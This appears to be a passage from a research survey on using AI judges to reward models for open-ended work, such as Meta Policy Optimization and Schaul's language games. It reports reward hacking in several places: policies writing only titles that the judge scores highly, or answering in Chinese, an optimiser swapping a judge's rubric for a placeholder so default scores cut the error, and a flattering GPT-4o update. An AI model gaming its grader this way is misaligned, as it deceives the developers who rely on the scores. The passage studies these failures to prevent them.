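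When an AI judge supplies only part of the reward for open-ended work, the other parts may measure something quite different. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains models to write research reports. An AI judge with a rubric supplies 0.5 of the reward, format and citation quality supply 0.2 each, and the use of search supplies 0.1. A report could therefore earn up to 0.5 without meeting any rubric item, and a well-formatted report could still mislead the judge about its content.

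Instead of averaging, a developer can let a failed check overrule the judge. In Wahi's prompt-optimisation system, a proposed change must pass both mechanical checks and an AI grader's review. Multiplying the two scores in the table would similarly give wrong answers no reward, though self-praise would still raise the reward for a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9. The drawback is that if every attempt in a group failed, the model would have nothing to learn from that group.

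### Revising the judge's instructions

A policy trained against a fixed set of grading instructions has plenty of time to find a loophole. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Policy Optimization, in which another AI model rewrites the judge's instructions during training. This second model reads a sample of recent answers, their scores and, where available, reference solutions. It then looks for wrong scores and loopholes, drafts more detailed criteria for each sampled answer, and merges the drafts into a single new prompt for the judge.

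They tested the method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write argumentative essays, with a revision every ten batches. GPT-4o then compared essays from the different versions. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, which can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Grading instructions | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Written by experts and fixed | 1084 | 706 |
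| Refined beforehand by an automatic tool | 970 | 1050 |
| Revised during training | 1168 | 1244 |

With the 72B judge, the revised instructions led the simple ones by 133 points, which means GPT-4o would prefer the essay from the revised version about 68 percent of the time. In the run rated 706, the policy often wrote only a title, and the judge often gave the title 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeats of that run also failed.

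Policies trained with revised instructions sometimes wrote only titles too, or answered in Chinese, but the revisions corrected these exploits. The method also saved considerable labour and did better than a prompt that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs, although all the essay ratings come from another AI judge.

On mathematics, where answers could be checked, revision helped much less. Accuracy was 50.4 percent with revision and 48.8 percent with the simple fixed prompt. Exact answer matching already supplied the reward about half the time, so revising the judge's instructions had less room to improve it.

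The model that revises the instructions can make mistakes as well. Wahi describes an optimiser that was supposed to bring a code judge's scores closer to reference scores, but replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without scores, and the test program filled in a 3 for each missing score. Since 3 was closer to the typical reference score than the judge's earlier ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system accepted the change.

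*Reward Engine* (2026) is more cautious. It tests a grader on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the grader still handles the earlier cases correctly, and then freezes the grader during use. This should prevent an accident like Wahi's, but a frozen grader can't adjust to a trick that the policy discovers later.

A model added to supervise the judge needs supervision too. *DUAL RM* calls this the Matryoshka Doll Problem, after the nested Russian dolls, and argues that it keeps developers dependent on costly human labels. In its solution, one reward model proposes criteria and uses them to improve an answer, and a second measures whether the answer got better. Because the second model's measurement is final, its errors go unchecked.

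### Language games and the meta-critic

Schaul proposes replacing the universal judge with many language games, each with its own narrow score. A language game is a set of rules for an interaction in language, written as code, that gives each player a score at the end. Examples include debate, negotiation, and an exercise in which one model tries to get another to break its rules. Schaul argues that people can design a reliable score for each narrow game, but that a single score for everything is much harder to get right.

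A person or system still has to choose the games. Schaul calls this the job of a "meta-critic", and argues that it should be easier than judging every answer because the meta-critic only has to decide whether a game does more good than harm overall. It can also decide after the agent has played for a while, and bad behaviour may be easier to spot once it appears than to rule out in advance.

If people can take part, one person could review 1,000 games at an hour each in about six months, whereas marking the four million answers in the earlier example would take 34 years. In a closed loop, though, the meta-critic has to be a program or a model, so it becomes another proxy for what the observer wants.

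Tolerating imperfect games also works only if their faults differ. Suppose each of 100 games moves the agent one unit towards what the observer wants, plus three units of error in a random direction. The useful part adds up to 100 units, while the errors partly cancel and typically add up to about 30. Now suppose every game also makes the agent half a unit more overconfident, perhaps because bluffing helps win both debates and negotiations. That adds up to 50 units, yet a meta-critic that looked at one game at a time would probably approve all 100 games. Similarly, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model flattering, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

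Schaul concedes that language games alone do not keep an agent aligned. The problem gets worse if the agent also invents its own games and chooses which to play, because the choice of games has no well-defined score. Schaul leaves open whether a substitute such as learning progress would be enough, but an agent that steadily got better at deceiving a gullible opponent would also score very well on that measure.

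The proposal therefore moves the alignment problem to the choice of games. This is still an improvement, because there are far fewer games than answers and people can read their rules. But choosing the games requires outside judgment, which a closed loop does not have.

### Does judging skill carry over?

These designs depend to varying degrees on the assumption that what a model learns from checkable feedback also helps where nothing can be checked. This is plausible for some skills, since a critic that learns to notice contradictions in proofs may well notice them in essays.

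But a critic can also do well on checkable tasks for reasons that don't apply to uncheckable ones. Suppose half of a policy's answers to mathematics problems sound confident, and 80 percent of those are right, compared with 40 percent of the hesitant ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a critic that picks whichever sounds more confident, and guesses when they sound alike, would be correct 71 percent of the time. On questions where confidence is unrelated to quality, it would do no better than chance, and nobody could tell this from its results in mathematics.

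The most direct test would be to train one critic with updates from checkable tasks and another without them, use each to train a writing model, and have people compare the two models' writing. The evidence discussed here is less direct.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to find documents and write answers from them. With sparse rewards, only about 6.5 percent of the groups of attempts gave the model anything useful to learn from. A denser reward based on retrieval results fixed this but did not improve performance on the task. Retrieval improved at both tested search depths only when the reward also included a rubric derived from experts. The gains also appeared on measures independent of the training judge, including scores from two judges that never saw the rubric.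 However, those judges could refer to the correct answer, which would not exist for a truly open-ended task.

In another favourable result, Kim and colleagues rewarded a model only for the quality of its reasoning about moral dilemmas, as graded by an AI judge, and then compared its verdicts with those of an online community. Agreement rose from 34 percent before training to 64 percent with fixed grading instructions and 69 percent with revised ones. However, some of the community's verdicts were more common than others, so the model may have improved partly by giving the most common verdict more often.

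Other results suggest that skill on a checkable task transfers poorly even to similar tasks. The successful judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues first learned to copy the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, then trained on a checkable reward for matching its scores. The second stage mainly taught them to format their verdicts, reducing malformed ones from 5–10 percent to less than 1 percent. Judges trained only on the checkable reward did not prevent reward hacking.

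Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an explanation for why their more accurate reasoning judges usually trained worse writers. The judges may have learned reasoning that led to the right labels on the training stories but became unreliable once the policy's stories changed. In both experiments, the judges had trained on the same kind of text they later graded. K2's critic has to apply what it learns from mathematics and code to creative writing, which is a much bigger change in the kind of text.
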